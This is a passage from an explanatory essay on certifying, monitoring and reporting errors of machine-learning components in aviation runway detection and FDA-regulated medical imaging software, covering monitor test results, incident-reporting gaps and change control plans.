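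The standard, ED-324, is late. The presentation gave a target of June 2026, and EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) moved it to the third quarter. In late October, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft with a target of 31 December 2026. An early SAE ballot drew about 1,800 comments. EASA's proposed rules already refer to the draft, so further delay could affect the rules too.

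The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has instead worked from individual applications. Collins Aerospace proposed a small neural network that recommends a cruising altitude to the pilot. Its low risk put it at level D, and the FAA agreed on a method for showing that it complied with existing rules. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the joint standard's emphasis on the development process and wants more evidence about the finished model, such as its expected error and its sensitivity to small changes in the input. This evidence is more useful for judging an event, because a well-documented process can still produce a detector that misses too many runways.

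### Monitors for a vision-based landing

An approved detector will still make errors, so developers may add monitors that reject doubtful images or results. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images taken during landing. They began with the classes of fault in the 2004 taxonomy and asked what kind of input would expose each one.

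| Problematic input | Typical fault behind it | Monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Outside the ODD, such as an approach that is too steep | Interaction fault, from use in the wrong conditions | Checks the aircraft's position and attitude against fixed limits |
| Inside the ODD but unlike the training images | Development fault, such as a gap in the data | Compares brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (a measure of visual complexity) with the training images |
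| Similar to the training images, but the network gets it wrong | Development or physical fault, or a subtle interaction fault such as a manipulated image | Compares the network's internal values with those from correct detections |

The mapping is less exact than the table suggests. Dario and colleagues accept that some faults do not correspond to any recognisable kind of input. For example, a damaged memory chip could make the detector fail on ordinary images. A rejection by the third monitor seldom shows why the network failed.

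They trained the detector on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways and tested it on 2,212 images of 79 others. They counted an image as wrong if the detector missed the runway, placed it too inaccurately or reported one that was not there, which happened in about 20% of the test images. The next table converts their results into numbers per 1,000 images.

| Monitor | Wrong results rejected | Wrong results let through | Correct results rejected |
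|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 202 | 0 |
| Operating conditions | 46 | 156 | 159 |
| Similarity to training images | 41 | 161 | 150 |
| Internal values | 40 | 162 | 66 |
| All three | 97 | 105 | 311 |

Dario and colleagues correctly conclude that the monitors complement each other, because together they catch almost as many errors as the sum of their separate totals. But the gain over chance is small. The three monitors reject 408 of every 1,000 images and catch 97 errors, while rejecting 408 at random would catch about 82. About 18% of the images that pass all three still produce errors. Only the monitor of internal values does much better than chance by itself, with errors in 38% of the images it rejects.

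The monitor of operating conditions enforces the limits of the approval and catches errors only as a by-product, so comparing it with chance is not entirely fair. If an aircraft is outside the approved approach path, rejecting the image is reasonable even when the detector happens to be right, because nobody has shown that it will be right next time.

The researchers then degraded the images. Under light random noise, the detector failed on 319 of 1,000 images. The similarity monitor caught all 319 failures, but it rejected 998 of the 1,000 images, including nearly every correct result. Under medium frosted blur, the detector failed on 386 images, and the similarity monitor missed 327 of these failures. Adding the monitor of internal values reduced the missed failures to 275. Under heavy noise, the monitor of internal values caught only 47 of 816 errors, probably because the noise disturbed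 the same network whose values the monitor was checking.

Dario and colleagues' treatment of fog shows how much a fault's class can depend on the available sensors. The ODD requires clear daylight, so fog is outside it. But the data contained no weather records, so the monitor of operating conditions could not check for fog, and the researchers treated foggy images as a departure from the training data. On an aircraft with a visibility sensor, the same image would count as an ODD violation. They judge that monitors which reject so many correct results are not ready for safety-critical use.

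### Whether aviation's incident reports can record such an error

In aviation, information about near misses comes from both people and flight recordings. In the United States, pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send confidential reports to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the FAA. NASA removes the names, and the FAA generally waives penalties for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, which gives people a reason to report their own mistakes. European law requires reports of listed occurrences, normally within 72 hours. Airlines also compare flight recordings with set limits, such as a maximum descent rate near the ground, to find events that the crew did not report.

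NASA's scheme for coding incident reports has no separate code for a trained model that gives a wrong answer when nothing has malfunctioned, and no standard field for the model's version or the image it received. Suppose a vision-based landing system places the runway 40 metres too far to the left, and the crew notices, breaks off the approach and files a report. Analysts can code software and automation as a contributing factor, and can describe a component as failed, malfunctioning, improperly operated or poorly designed. The last of these is closest to what the car industry calls a functional insufficiency. Anyone looking for similar events would have to search the written accounts, in which one pilot may have blamed the autopilot and another the camera.

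If the crew can see the runway and correct the aircraft's path by hand, they may regard the approach as normal and not know there was an error. A monitor could flag the error automatically, but with the rejection rates in the landing study, three-quarters of the flags would be on correct results. EASA's requirement for recordings would help more, since engineers could later compare the detector's output with the runway's surveyed position. Even then, voluntary reports could not provide an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar events went unreported.

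### What counts as a malfunction of a medical device

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended. The specifications include the claims on its label. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to report a malfunction that would be likely to cause or contribute to a death or serious injury if it recurred. They must also report deaths and serious injuries that the device may have contributed to.

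This definition works well for an infusion pump that delivers twice the set dose. It is harder to apply to a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans and has a labelled sensitivity of 90%, meaning that it finds nine bleeds in ten. A program that misses one bleed may still be performing as labelled, but a group of cases can show that it has fallen below its specification. For example, if the program misses nine of a hospital's 40 confirmed bleeds, a program with a true sensitivity of 90% would miss nine or more only about 1.6% of the time. To detect such a shortfall, someone at the hospital has to keep the program's outputs and match them with the final diagnoses.

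Besides malfunctions, the reporting duty covers serious injuries that may result from inadequate design or labelling or from user error, so a missed bleed can be reportable even if the program met its specification. But someone first has to connect the injury with the program, and if a radiologist also missed the bleed, the hospital may record a human error. Doctors' reports to the FDA are voluntary, and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries but not malfunctions that hurt nobody. A wrong prediction that a doctor corrects in time can therefore easily go unreported, although a report of the near miss would be valuable.

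### What the reports contain

*More than Algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) provided an early baseline by examining 266 events that involved machine-learning devices and were reported to the FDA's public database between 2015 and October 2021.

| Consequence | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Hazard that could have caused harm | 66% |
| Actual harm | 16% |
| Effect on the delivery of care | 9% |
| Near miss, where someone intervened | 4% |
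| No harm or consequence | 3% |
| Complaint | 2% |

Problems with the data going into the device, such as faulty image acquisition, contributed to 82% of the events that Lyell and colleagues analysed. They attributed 93% of events to the device and 7% to how people used it. Use problems were about four times as likely to cause harm, but that comparison rests on only about 19 use-related events. The high share of input problems is weak evidence that algorithms rarely err, because these reports, like programmers' bug records, over-represent faults that people notice at once.

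Handley and colleagues (2024) tested how well such reports can identify problems with AI. Of 429 reports on AI-enabled devices, they judged 108 to be potentially related to the AI, and another 148 contained too little information to tell. A larger study by Babic and colleagues (2025) covered about 950 devices that the FDA had authorised between 2010 and 2023. A handful of devices accounted for nearly all the reports, and the researchers concluded that the existing system is inadequate for assessing the safety of AI devices. A device with no reports may be safe, little used or making errors that nobody has noticed, and the database doesn't show which.

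### Setting the limit before the update

The FDA's predetermined change control plan is a more suitable tool for changes to a learned component. Since December 2022, US law has let the agency authorise such a plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Other changes that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness generally need a new application.

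The FDA's December 2024 final guidance for AI-enabled software recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing the software have three parts. The first describes the planned modifications. The second sets out the acceptance criteria and how the manufacturer will collect data and retrain, test and release the model. The third weighs the benefits and risks of the changes. The guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer must keep to the plan that the agency authorised.

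Suppose the maker of the brain-scan program wants to retrain it on images from a new scanner. Its plan, with figures invented for this example, allows release only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity is at least 88% on scans not used in training. The plan also sets a minimum for the share of healthy patients correctly cleared, and allows no drop of more than 2 percentage points for any listed age group.

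If the new version finds 455 of 500 bleeds, its measured sensitivity is 91%, with a standard error of √(0.91 × 0.09 / 500), or about 1.3 points. The lower end of the interval is about 88.5%, so the version passes that criterion. If it finds 182 of 200, the measured sensitivity is still 91%, but the lower end is about 87% and the company can't release it. The company can't decide after seeing the result that 87% is close enough, whereas a company judging a vehicle recall with no published limit could make that kind of decision.

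The plan's protection depends on the test data. If the company tests ten updates on the same 500 scans and keeps adjusting the model to those scans, later results may overstate how well it performs in hospitals. The criteria also cover only what somebody thought to list. A new version could meet all of them and still miss more bleeds than the previous version in patients with old surgical clips.

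### A misplaced runway and a missed tumour

A hypothetical program checks chest scans for possible tumours. In January it does not mark a small spot, and the radiologist also reports a clear scan. In October a biopsy of the same spot finds cancer. Three radiologists then review the January scan. Two see a suspicious nodule, and the third sees what looks like a blood vessel.

Whether the program made an error depends on which answer counts as correct. If the standard is the biopsy, the program missed a cancer, although a biopsy in October can't prove what an expert should have seen in January. If the standard is a majority vote of the three radiologists, it missed a visible nodule, but if all three must agree, the scan is excluded. The radiologists also know how the case ended, which makes the nodule look more obvious. A fairer test would mix the scan with others and show them to readers who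 don't know the outcome. Developers also have to choose a standard when they label their training data, so two companies can report different sensitivities for equally good programs.

| | Runway detector | Chest-scan program |
|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the correct answer | Surveyors and navigation instruments | Pathologists, later scans or a panel of radiologists |
| When an error becomes visible | Often within seconds, if the crew can see the runway | Days to years later, or never |
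| Who decides that it was acceptable | The aviation authority sets the limits, and accident investigators and the authority review serious events | The FDA accepts a level of performance, the manufacturer first decides whether to report an event, and a hospital or court may judge the care |

The delay makes the medical error harder to investigate. By October the manufacturer may have updated the program, and the hospital may not have kept the January output. Engineers could rerun the old version on the old scan only if both still exist. An aircraft with suitable recordings could provide the image, the output and the runway's true position on the day of the event. Poor visibility reduces aviation's advantage, because the crew can't easily check the detector on the approaches where they need it most.

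Responsibility for judging whether a fault is acceptable is also more divided in medicine. The manufacturer can conclude that the miss was within the labelled sensitivity, and the hospital can conclude that many competent radiologists would have overlooked the same spot. Both may be right, but neither review measures how often the program and the radiologist miss the same cancers, which determines how much the program protects the patient.
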